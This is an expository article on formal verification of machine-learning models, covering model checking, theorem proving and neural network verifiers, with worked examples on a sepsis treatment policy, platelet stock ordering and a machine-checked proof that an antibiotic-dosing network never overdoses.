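# Model checking and theorem proving for machine-learning systems in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity

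## Specifications, model checking and theorem proving applied to learned models

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to establish that a system meets an exact statement of how it should behave. Engineers have long used it on computer chips, communication protocols and aircraft software, where even a rare fault can ruin a product or kill someone. Researchers now apply it to models learned from data, including models that recommend treatment for hospital patients, score loan applicants or flag network attacks.

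Most of the vocabulary comes from two older methods. Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model of a system to decide whether a property holds. Theorem proving derives a property as a theorem, with a program checking every step. Both start from a specification, an exact statement in logic or mathematics of what the system must or must not do.

Rules in ordinary language are rarely precise enough to serve as specifications. "Do not overdose the patient" becomes a specification only after someone has defined the drug, the amount that counts as an overdose and the patients the rule covers. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes the same work in aviation. One rule of the air requires two aircraft that meet head-on, with a danger of collision, to each turn right. Before a computer can check an automatic pilot against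 that rule, someone has to choose the angles that count as head-on and the distance that counts as dangerous. The rulebook is about 15,000 words long, and the team that tried this formalised three short passages of it.

### Proof, testing and the missing definition of "correct"

Testing a system on sample inputs can reveal faults, but it cannot establish that none exist unless the tester tries every input. A credit model with ten inputs, each rounded to one of a hundred values, has 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. Many neural networks take continuous inputs, which cannot all be tried one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, faced this problem with networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, which Katz and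 colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faults in the cases between them.

A proof covers every input in a stated region, even when the region contains infinitely many. But it establishes only the property in the specification. A network can satisfy that property and still perform its task poorly, which testing on real cases can reveal.

Programmers usually know what their code should do and can write it down as a specification. A sorting program, for example, should return the same items in ascending order. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained network, and people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general procedure for getting from one to the other. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives the example of an animal image classifier. It is extremely hard to state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do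 so would probably not need the network.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a network cannot learn a requirement such as "a tiny change in the input should change the output very little" from the training data alone, because the requirement concerns inputs that are not in the data. They add that a specification should cover exactly the inputs the network will meet in use, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. The usual workaround is to draw a small region around each training example and specify how the network should behave inside those regions.

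People can write partial specifications, each stating one property that any acceptable model should have. Bollig gives several examples. A loan decision should not depend on gender or ethnicity. A small network that replaces a large one should assign every input to the same class as the large one. A forecast based on the ages of a group of people should not change when the ages are listed in a different order. A model that satisfies all of these properties may still make incorrect decisions, such as refusing loans it should approve.

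### Model checking

In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France wrote the papers that founded model checking. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), explains that people previously built proofs of programs by hand from axioms, and that a short program might need a long proof. Model checking avoids proofs by treating the system as a finite graph and searching it.

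Each point in the graph is a state, a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, and each arrow is a transition, a step the system can take. For example, a model of a hospital pump that pushes a drug into a vein might record whether the motor is on and whether the door over the drug line is open, which gives four states. The pump starts with the motor off and the door closed. A nurse can open or close the door at any time. The motor can start only when the door is closed, and it can stop at any time.

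The specification is that the motor never runs with the door open. In temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time, this is written □¬(motor on ∧ door open), where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model checker starts at the initial state and follows every arrow. One step leads to "motor off, door open" or to "motor on, door closed". If a nurse opens the door in the second of these states, the pump enters the forbidden state "motor on, door open". The checker then stops and prints the run that led there, in which the motor starts and then the door opens. A concrete input or run that violates the specification is called a counterexample, and Clarke recalls that some people use model checkers only to find counterexamples.

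Suppose the engineer now adds a switch that cuts the motor whenever the door opens. A second search reaches three states, and every transition out of them leads back to one of the three, so the forbidden state is unreachable however long the pump runs.

A property containing "eventually" needs a different sort of counterexample. An example is "whenever the motor is on, it eventually goes off", written □(motor on → ◇ motor off), where ◇ means "eventually". The repaired pump fails this property because nothing in the model forces the motor to stop, and the checker returns a run that loops forever with the motor on. A real drug bag runs empty, but the model doesn't include a bag. The engineer has to decide whether to fix the pump or the model, because no search can determine which one is wrong.

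Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. This sense of safety is narrower than the everyday one. Sogokon and colleagues note that industrial safety requirements often include deadlines and other demands that computer scientists would not count as safety.

No temporal logic can express every requirement. Linear temporal logic describes single runs, so it cannot express "it is always possible to get back to the start", which concerns runs the system could take but may never take. Computation tree logic can express this because it describes branching futures. Deadlines such as "within ten minutes" call for logics with clocks. Where each step has a known probability, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of an outcome. When Sifakis surveyed the field in 2009, some requirements, including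 privacy, had no good formal language.

The other obstacle is size. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states overall, so much of the research since 1981 has gone into compact ways of storing and exploring them. The result also applies only to the model, so if the graph leaves out something the real system can do, the search will not cover it.

Model checking suits a learned model best when the model chooses actions one after another. In each state the trained policy picks an action, and the checker explores the states that can follow. The checker needs a model of the policy and also a model of its environment, such as how patients respond to drugs, which someone has to supply.

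### Theorem proving

A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted core, the kernel, checks. The user defines the objects, states a theorem about them and gives a proof, and the kernel checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that keeping the trusted core small reduces the room for error. Whoever writes the proof need not be reliable, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs.

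The logics in these tools can express theorems about infinitely many states, about real numbers, or about every program in a language. Urban and Miné cite CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) whose developers used Rocq to prove that the translated program behaves as the source does, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. Model checkers for temporal logic are not built for such statements. However, no algorithm can settle every statement in logics this expressive, so someone has to find the proof. In 2021 Urban and Miné could still write that the only limit was the user's ingenuity, time and dedication.

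AI can now supply some of the ingenuity that formal proofs require. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) describes a similar approach for production cryptographic code, in which extraction tools translate Rust code into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and AI provers write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

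The kernel cannot check whether a theorem states the intended property. A correct proof that a dose stays under 500 milligrams does not show that the dose is safe if the safe limit is 50. The kernel also does not compare the Lean version of a program with the original, which is left to the translation tools. In slides from June, Lean (2026) lists as an open issue that automatically generating proof obligations from code inside a proof assistant has not yet scaled.

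For a trained network, the user enters the learned weights as constants in a definition and proves a theorem about the output. Unlike a sorting program, whose logic a proof can follow step by step, the weights have no design that a person could use in an argument. The proof therefore mostly has to work through cases, which specialised programs do better.

### Neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers form a third family. A verifier tries to decide whether a network meets a specification for every input in a stated region. Like a model checker, it is automatic, covers all cases and returns a counterexample when the property fails. Like a theorem prover, it works on logical formulas, and showing that no violation exists amounts to a proof. It is strictly neither, since it usually examines a single pass through the network, with no states over time, and usually no kernel rechecks its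 reasoning. Much of the proof work on credit models and on detectors of attacks and malware depends on these verifiers, so an account limited to model checking and theorem proving in the strict sense would omit it.

The method is easiest to see on a ReLU network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, and outputs y = max(0, z). The sum is a linear equation. The maximum is not, but it splits into two cases that are:

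- the unit is inactive: z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
- the unit is active: z > 0 and y = z.

The verifier represents the network as a list of linear equations plus a choice between two cases for each unit. The specification requires that every input satisfying a condition P gives an output satisfying a condition Q. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input for which P holds and Q fails. If the combined constraints have no solution, the property is proved. Once the verifier has picked a case for every unit, the remaining constraints are linear and standard algorithms solve them quickly, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

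### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose a user wants a proof that f(x) is at most 1.5.

The quick way is to bound each unit separately. With x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. This bounds f between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. That range includes 1.6, so this gives no proof. The fault is in the calculation, which ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. For f to reach 2, the first unit would need x = 2 while the second needed x ≤ 1.

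The exact method splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. For x from 1 to 2, both units are active, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of f is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the claim that f is at most 1.5.

A verifier reaches the same conclusion by searching for a violation, an x between 0 and 2 with f(x) > 1.5, and finding none. The two units allow four combinations of cases, but x is never negative here, so the first unit needs no split and two combinations remain. One requires both x ≤ 1 and x > 1.5, and the other requires 1 > 1.5, so neither has a solution.

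Suppose the claim is instead "f(x) is always below 0.5", which is false. The verifier looks for an x with f(x) ≥ 0.5. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, would begin with a guess that breaks some constraints and repair them one at a time. Suppose it starts with x = 0 and f = 0. The output is too low, so it raises f to 0.5, which forces the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, making x = 0.5. The second unit's sum is now −0.5 and its output is 0, as the ReLU rule requires. Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex has found it without a split.

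A third method takes less computation than splitting and gives tighter bounds than bounding units separately. ReLU(x − 1) is never smaller than x − 1, so for x from 0 to 2, f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the claim about 1.5. Verifiers that use linear bound propagation carry bounds of this form through every layer as linear expressions in the input instead of plain numbers. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the problem into parts and bounds each part again, a procedure called branch and bound.

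A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Bounding each unit separately is sound because the range −1 to 2 contains every true value of f, but it is incomplete because it leaves a true claim unproved. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that when an approximate method like this fails, the user does not know whether the property holds. Case splitting is complete, but it can take too long to be practical. Both guarantees usually assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

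### From three neurons to an annual competition

Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks. The method passed the constraints to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The test network had three neurons in its hidden layer. In 2017, Reluplex made the approach practical for networks with a few hundred units by building the ReLU rule into the solver and delaying case splits. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only after five attempts to repair the unit's values. With a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight of the simple questions it was tested on about two of the aircraft networks. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, and none of four general-purpose SMT solvers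 answered more than two.

Katz and colleagues checked the property that when an intruding aircraft is far away and slow, "clear of conflict" never receives the worst score of the five possible advisories. Reluplex correctly found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The specification was too strict because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which could be something other than "clear of conflict" even for a distant intruder.

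Marabou succeeded Reluplex, but researchers still extend the original method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, placed first among thirteen tools in the annual competition. Because the field values soundness, a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 and a timeout earns nothing. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

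### What the properties range over

Local robustness means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Formally, for a sample x̂ and a small distance ε, every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε receives the same class as x̂. The property is popular partly because specifying it takes only a sample and a distance, with no knowledge of the subject. It is a weak property, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust, and a proof for one sample covers only inputs within ε of that sample.

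A global property must hold over the whole input space or a region defined by rules. One example is "If the intruder is directly ahead and closing in, never advise clear of conflict", which the engineers who designed the system had to write. Some global properties compare two inputs, as in the loan example, where two applicants differ only in gender. The verifier checks such a property by putting two copies of the network into the same set of constraints and searching for a pair of applicants who receive different decisions. The second copy doubles the number of units the search has to split.

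The properties that matter in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity are mostly of these kinds:

- Safety bound: the output never leaves a stated range, so that a dose, say, never exceeds a maximum.
- Probability of an outcome: the chance of reaching a given state, such as the death of a patient, stays below or above a stated figure.
- Monotonicity: a rise in one input, with the others unchanged, never moves the output the wrong way. A higher income never lowers a credit score.
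- Equal treatment: two people who differ only in a protected feature receive the same decision.
- Robustness: small changes to an input, including changes an attacker chooses, do not alter the answer.
- Rule compliance: every action satisfies a set of written rules, for example a cap on the size of a trade.

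## A sepsis treatment policy examined with a probabilistic model checker

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. Doctors in intensive care repeatedly decide how to treat it, chiefly how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor to give. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each dose changes the patient's condition and so affects the next decision. Model checking suits a program that chooses these doses because the program acts step by step.

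In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to choose the doses and examined it with Storm, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In Gross's model of patients, the network's treatment gives a 0.8751 chance of survival, and no other way of choosing doses does better. The figure's usefulness to a doctor depends on the hospital records behind the model and on how researchers turned them into states and probabilities.

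### Markov decision processes and PCTL

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so two patients in the same state have the same prospects whatever happened to them before. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Fixing a policy turns the model into a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities but no choice of action.

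Gross illustrates this with a model of four states. The patient starts in state 0. State 2 is survival, state 3 is death and state 1 is a condition in between. Doctors can choose between two treatments in state 0:

- Treatment a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7.
- Treatment a1 leads to death with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4.

State 1 has only one treatment, after which the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2. Gross wrote the model for Storm in the PRISM language, where the line for treatment a0 is [a0] s=0 → 0.7:(s′=1) + 0.3:(s′=2).

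The calculation works backwards from the final outcomes. A patient in state 1 survives with probability 0.8, so a patient in state 0 survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 under a0 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under a1. These are the highest and lowest survival probabilities that any policy can achieve in this model.

Larger models need one equation for each state. If x(s) is the best achievable chance of survival from state s, then x is 1 for survival, 0 for death, and everywhere else

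x(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst policy. With the policy fixed there is nothing to maximise, and the equations are linear.

Storm accepts questions about such models in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to computation tree logic, a temporal logic of branching futures. The formula ◇ survived is true of a run that eventually reaches survival. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", is true of a run that reaches a state where ψ holds and satisfies φ at every step before that. A user can ask whether the probability of survival is at least 0.8, written P≥0.8(◇ survived), or ask for the probability itself, written P=?(◇ survived). When the policy is not fixed, Pmax and Pmin give the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies.

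The "until" operator can express how a patient survives. Suppose state 1 in the small model stands for organ failure. The best chance of surviving without organ failure, Pmax(¬failure U survived), is 0.3, because only the direct route under a0 leads to survival without passing through state 1. The lowest chance of ever having organ failure, Pmin(◇ failure), is 0.4. The policy that achieves it is a1, under which 60% of patients die before their organs can fail. The policy that minimizes organ failure can therefore also have the lowest survival rate.

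### From 17,000 patients to 717 states

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built the patient model in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) as a test environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They used the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012.

The benchmark follows a design that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides each stay into four-hour blocks and describes the patient in each block by 47 numbers, including age, blood pressure and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks, and each group became a state, with the average of its members as its centre. After some unusable groups were removed, the benchmark has 716 states, three of which only mark the end of a case. Five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors, including zero, give 25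 actions. A patient counts as a survivor if alive after 90 days.

The transition probabilities are frequencies. If doctors gave treatment a to patients in state s a hundred times, and 12 of those patients were in state s′ four hours later, then P(s, a, s′) is 0.12. Frequencies from a handful of cases are unreliable, so Choudhary and colleagues excluded any treatment that doctors had given 20 times or fewer in a state. A policy that selects an excluded treatment gets the average result of the permitted ones. As a result, a policy that picks doses at random has a survival probability of 0.78, the same as the policy estimated from the clinicians' choices. Among the real patients, 77% survived.

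Gross added a starting state from which patients enter the model in the same proportions as in the records, bringing the total to 717 states. The PRISM file identifies each state only by a number, because writing out all 47 measurements produced files of several gigabytes that exhausted the model checkers' memory. To allow questions about measurements such as blood pressure, COOL-MC, the tool Gross used to run Storm, looks up the centre of each state and attaches labels according to rules the user sets. For example, "high SOFA" marks states in the top quarter for the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.

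### Bounds that hold for every policy

Gross first ran Storm on the whole model without fixing a policy, so the results apply to any policy for this benchmark, learned or not.

| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever entering a high-SOFA state | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Reaching a high-SOFA state | 0.4428 | not reported |
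| Reaching low blood pressure (bottom quarter) | 0.5274 | not reported |
| Reaching high SOFA and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Reaching high SOFA and low blood pressure together | 0.1865 | not reported |
| Death without ever entering a high-SOFA state | 0.0504 | not reported |
| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | not reported |

In this model, the choice of doses changes the probability of survival by about 24 percentage points. The lower figure, 0.633, is for the worst policy that uses only treatments clinicians gave more than 20 times to patients in the same state, so it does not describe neglect or gross error. If clinicians almost never withheld fluids from a certain kind of patient, for example, the model has no estimate of what happens when they do.

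Gross describes severe organ dysfunction as "largely unavoidable" because no policy brings the chance of a high-SOFA state below 0.4428. The bound is correct, but part of it does not depend on treatment, because it counts patients who are already in such a state on admission. The policy that reaches the minimum may do so partly by letting patients die early, as a1 does in the four-state model. The policy with the best survival could have a higher rate of organ dysfunction, which Gross does not report. High SOFA here means the top quarter in this benchmark, which does not correspond to a threshold that doctors use.

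In practice, the figure of 0.0504 means that at least 5% of patients die without passing through a high-SOFA state under every policy, so an alarm triggered only by those states would miss these patients.

### The trained network

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced the tool in *COOL-MC* to link reinforcement-learning software with Storm. COOL-MC starts at the initial state, feeds that state's measurements into the network and records the resulting action. It then adds the states that can follow this action and does the same for each of them, until no new states appear. The result is the Markov chain that the policy induces, which Storm can check like any other. The method works for any type of network because it uses only the network's outputs.

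The sepsis network has four layers of 512 units. Gross first trained it to copy the actions of an optimal policy that Storm had already computed, a technique called behavioural cloning. Gross then trained it by reinforcement learning on 25,000 simulated cases with a shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that breaks a rule. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes the usual rule, which allows an action only if the system can still meet its safety requirement afterwards with at least a set probability. Gross's shield was stricter. It allowed only actions that Storm had identified as optimal and replaced any other with a randomly chosen optimal one.

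The trained network's survival probability, 0.8751, equals the best possible value to four decimal places. This was expected, since both the examples and the shield contained the answer. The result confirms that the network makes no mistakes that noticeably reduce survival in the model. This is worth checking because a network that imitates well on average can still go wrong in rare states. The result does not show that training discovered a good treatment strategy, because Storm had found one before training began.

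Gross gives three reasons for training a network when the optimal policy is already known. The network takes measurements as input and can return a dose for a patient who matches none of the centres, whereas the optimal policy only lists an action for each of 717 numbered states. For larger models, it may be possible to check one trained policy but not to compute the optimal one. Researchers can also apply COOL-MC's explanation methods to the network to see what its decisions depend on.

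In the induced chain, the policy gives neither fluids nor vasopressors in 32.4% of states, the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%, and the maximum dose of both in 2.8%. Among patients, 21.59% survive without ever receiving either, 54.14% receive maximum fluids without a vasopressor at some point, and 10.29% receive the maximum dose of both at some point. "No treatment" here means only that a patient receives neither fluids nor vasopressors, because the model has no actions for antibiotics or any other care.

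These queries describe the policy but set no limits that it must respect. The literature on the benchmark suggests at least one. Choudhary and colleagues warn that vasopressor doses should change gradually, since abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and that a policy based only on the current state may produce many sudden jumps. Because COOL-MC labels each state with the dose chosen there, a PCTL query could be used to compute the probability that a patient goes from no vasopressor to the maximum dose within one four-hour step. Gross's published queries do not include this check.

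### Reliance on the previous dose

Gross also used two methods to test which of the 47 measurements drive the network's decisions. Feature pruning removes one input from the network, rebuilds the chain and recalculates survival. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input between states and measures how much the chosen actions change.

Both methods identified the total fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important input. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other input, and it ranked first for permutation importance in 93.4% of states. Every patient passes through at least one of those states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the state of the patient's organs. This strategy could fail in a hospital where past doses and present condition are related differently, and it cannot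 be detected from the survival figure.

The benchmark may be partly responsible. If doctors tended to keep doses steady, the treatments they gave more than 20 times in a state would be close to the previous dose, and any policy limited to those treatments would appear to follow it. The network also only had to tell a few hundred fixed points apart, and an input that varies widely between them makes that easier. Deciding between these explanations would require tests on measurements other than the cluster centres.

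### What the exact figures leave out

Storm's results are exact for the benchmark, apart from numerical error, but the benchmark's probabilities are estimates. To test their choice of threshold, Choudhary and colleagues lowered the minimum number of uses for a permitted treatment from 20 to 5, the value in the 2018 design. The best achievable survival rose from 0.88 to 0.96. They suspect that the optimal policy was exploiting rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. A search for the best policy always favours lucky estimates, and a threshold of 20 reduces this effect without removing it. Gross reports the "hard bound" to four decimal places, although changing the threshold shifts it by eight percentage points.

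Statistics can put a size on the uncertainty. Galesloot and colleagues turn counts into intervals with Hoeffding's inequality. If N patients received a treatment, the true probability of a given next state lies within

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the observed frequency, except with probability δ. The smallest count that the benchmark accepts is 21. With δ = 0.05, η is then √(3.69/42), or about 0.30. Suppose the 0.8 in the four-state model came from 21 patients. The true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and survival under the better treatment anywhere from 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 to 1. Common treatments have larger counts and narrower intervals, and other statistical methods are less cautious than Hoeffding's. On the other hand, a guarantee that covers every transition at once needs a much smaller δ for each, which widens the intervals again.

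A model checker can work with such intervals by assuming the least favourable values within them. Galesloot and colleagues use this method to build shields from a fixed set of records, so their guarantee holds with a stated confidence even though nobody knows the true probabilities. They still need to know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, use intervals to find the smallest set of past decisions that would have had to change for a better outcome. In their leading example, a changed dose may appear to save a sepsis patient under the estimated probabilities, while other models that fit the records equally well predict the same bad outcome. In their sepsis test, with 100,000 simulated cases, the outcome they could guarantee was slightly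 worse than the one calculated from the true model. Gross's bounds for ICU-Sepsis use the single estimates instead of intervals.

COOL-MC ran the network only on the cluster centres, a few hundred points in a 47-dimensional space, and real patients' measurements almost never match a centre exactly. A hospital could assign each patient to the nearest state and give the network that state's centre, and the network would then choose the doses that Gross checked. If the hospital gave the network the patient's own measurements instead, it could choose a different dose, and the analysis does not limit how different. Ruling that out takes a proof over every real-valued input, which is a task for a neural network verifier.

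Gross adds that the records reflect practice from 2001 to 2012 and that clinical standards have since changed. Gross and Choudhary et al. both say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

### Platelet stocks, where the smaller chain pays off

COOL-MC's main claimed advantage is that it builds only the states a policy can reach. The sepsis case did not test this, because the induced chain had all 717 states of the full model and Storm handled the full model without difficulty. The chain did have fewer transitions (35,045 against 112,821). The 2022 tool paper includes a harder case, in which an agent avoids obstacles on a grid. The full model, with about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, exhausted the memory of a laptop with 8 gigabytes. The induced chain, with 1 million states and 29 million transitions, fitted in memory and took 52 minutes to build.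 On a slightly larger grid, where the chain had 3 million states, the check also failed.

The reduction in states was clearer when *COOL-MC* (Gross, March 2026) applied the tool to a model of a Dutch blood bank. Platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, keep for about five days, so the bank has to order enough to meet uncertain demand without letting stock expire. The full model had 1,684,220 states, and the chain induced by a trained ordering policy had 5,209, a reduction of more than 99.6%.

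This network learned by reinforcement learning alone, with shortages penalized five times as heavily as expired units. Storm calculated a 2.9% chance that the bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) and a 1.1% chance that its storage fills up. An "until" query showed that about half of the stockouts come without warning, with stock falling from at least five units to none in a single step.

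The full model was still small enough for Storm to compute an optimal policy, which has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of a stockout. The network's risk is 2.9%, roughly 90 million times higher. Without that comparison, a manager could know the network's risk but not that a far safer policy exists. The induced chain shows only how one policy performs, so as models grow and the optimal policy becomes harder to compute, it is harder to judge how good a verified figure is.

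### Proofs about groups of patients

By contrast, *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) studies health models with a few simple states, in which a machine-learning model predicts each patient's chance of moving between states from features such as age and sex. Analysts usually simulate many patients and average the results. Maaz and Chan instead search a defined group for the patient with the highest or lowest value of some outcome, such as the highest expected cost or the lowest chance of recovery. They state this as an optimisation problem, calculate limits on each quantity in the problem in turn to shrink the search, and use a commercial solver for the rest.

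Their example follows people after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, using a model with 20 states and a decision tree trained on 22,017 Canadian cases. The best possible net monetary benefit, a measure that combines health gains and costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women. This figure compares the most favourable case for each sex, not the average patient.

Unlike the 717-state analysis, this result covers every combination of features in the group, including combinations that no patient in the data had. Such a result is much harder to obtain when the learned part is a neural network. The method solved every test with one hidden layer but often ran out of time with two hidden layers of 20 units each. Gross's sepsis network has 2,048 units. COOL-MC could check a network of that size because it evaluated the network only at fixed inputs.

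## An antibiotic dosing network with a machine-checked proof against overdose

A proof about a dosing network can cover every real-valued input in a range and every later dose if the specification is narrow enough. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little can leave the infection uncured. In a study the paper cites, the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients.

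The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and a single output. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days, using a hand-written rule to choose the doses, and trained the network to copy the rule on 80% of the roughly 2,400 resulting decisions. Their main theorem, proved in Rocq, is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives.

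### The drug equation

The theorem relies on a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A patient swallows a dose D, the gut absorbs it at a rate kₐ and the body eliminates it at a rate kₑ. After t hours, the dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises while absorption outpaces elimination, reaches a peak and then falls.

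Take an illustrative patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres. The peak comes when the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when kₑe^(−kₑt) = kₐe^(−kₐt). Solving for t gives

t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) = ln(10) / 0.9 ≈ 2.56 hours.

At that moment the two exponentials are 0.7743 and 0.0774, so each milligram adds K = (0.7743 − 0.0774) / 45 ≈ 0.0155 mg/L to the concentration. The concentration is proportional to the dose, so a dose of D milligrams has a peak of K·D mg/L.

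For a course of treatment, the model adds the contributions of all the doses. This sum is exact because elimination in the model is proportional to concentration, so each dose's contribution decays as if the others were absent. Sirman and colleagues instead call the sum an overestimate, arguing that the body eliminates more drug when the concentration is higher. The proof does have a safety margin, but it comes from a later step.

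### From a limit at all times to a rule for one dose

The theorem covers infinitely many moments and any number of doses. To prove it, Sirman and colleagues look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Theirs is that the current concentration plus the peak of the next dose stays within the limit. If L is the limit, c the concentration when a dose is due and f(c) the dose the network chooses, the requirement is that

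c + C(f(c), t) ≤ L for every c from 0 to L and every time t.

This can't go to a network verifier as it stands, because t appears inside exponentials and verifiers such as Marabou accept only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. However, no moment is worse than the peak, so it is enough to check t = t*. The exponentials then become constants, and the requirement becomes

c + K·f(c) ≤ L.

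Both c and f(c) are now multiplied only by fixed numbers, so the condition is linear. For the illustrative patient, with a limit of 20 mg/L and a current level of 10 mg/L, the next dose may add at most 10 mg/L. The largest safe dose is therefore 10/K, or about 646 mg.

The margin comes from adding the current level to the new dose's peak as if none of the old drug left the blood. In the model, the old drug has fallen from 10 to 7.7 mg/L by the time the new dose peaks, and the total never rises above about 18 mg/L.

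The constants e^(−kₑt*) and e^(−kₐt*) are usually irrational, so the specification uses rounded bounds. The rounding has to err towards a higher concentration. When the drug enters the blood faster than it leaves (kₐ > kₑ), the fraction in the equation and the difference between the exponentials are both positive, so the first exponential should be rounded up and the second down. When kₐ < kₑ, both are negative and the rounding directions reverse. The prose of *Vancomycert* swaps these two cases, but the code handles them correctly. For the illustrative patient, rounding to 0.775 and 0.077 lowers the largest safe dose by about 1 mg.

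### Induction over doses

A proof by induction shows that this rule is enough. The claim holds after the first dose, and if it holds after any given number of doses, it also holds after one more.

The first dose adds at most K·f(c), which by the invariant is at most L − c, so the concentration stays below L.

Now suppose the claim holds for the doses so far, and the patient takes another. The claim still holds up to that moment because the new dose has had no effect yet. The theorem requires doses to be at least t* apart, so every earlier dose is past its peak by then, and together the earlier doses never again contribute more than c′, the level at the moment of the new dose. The new dose adds at most K·f(c′). The network satisfies the rule at every level from 0 to L, so c′ + K·f(c′) ≤ L, and the claim holds for the longer course too.

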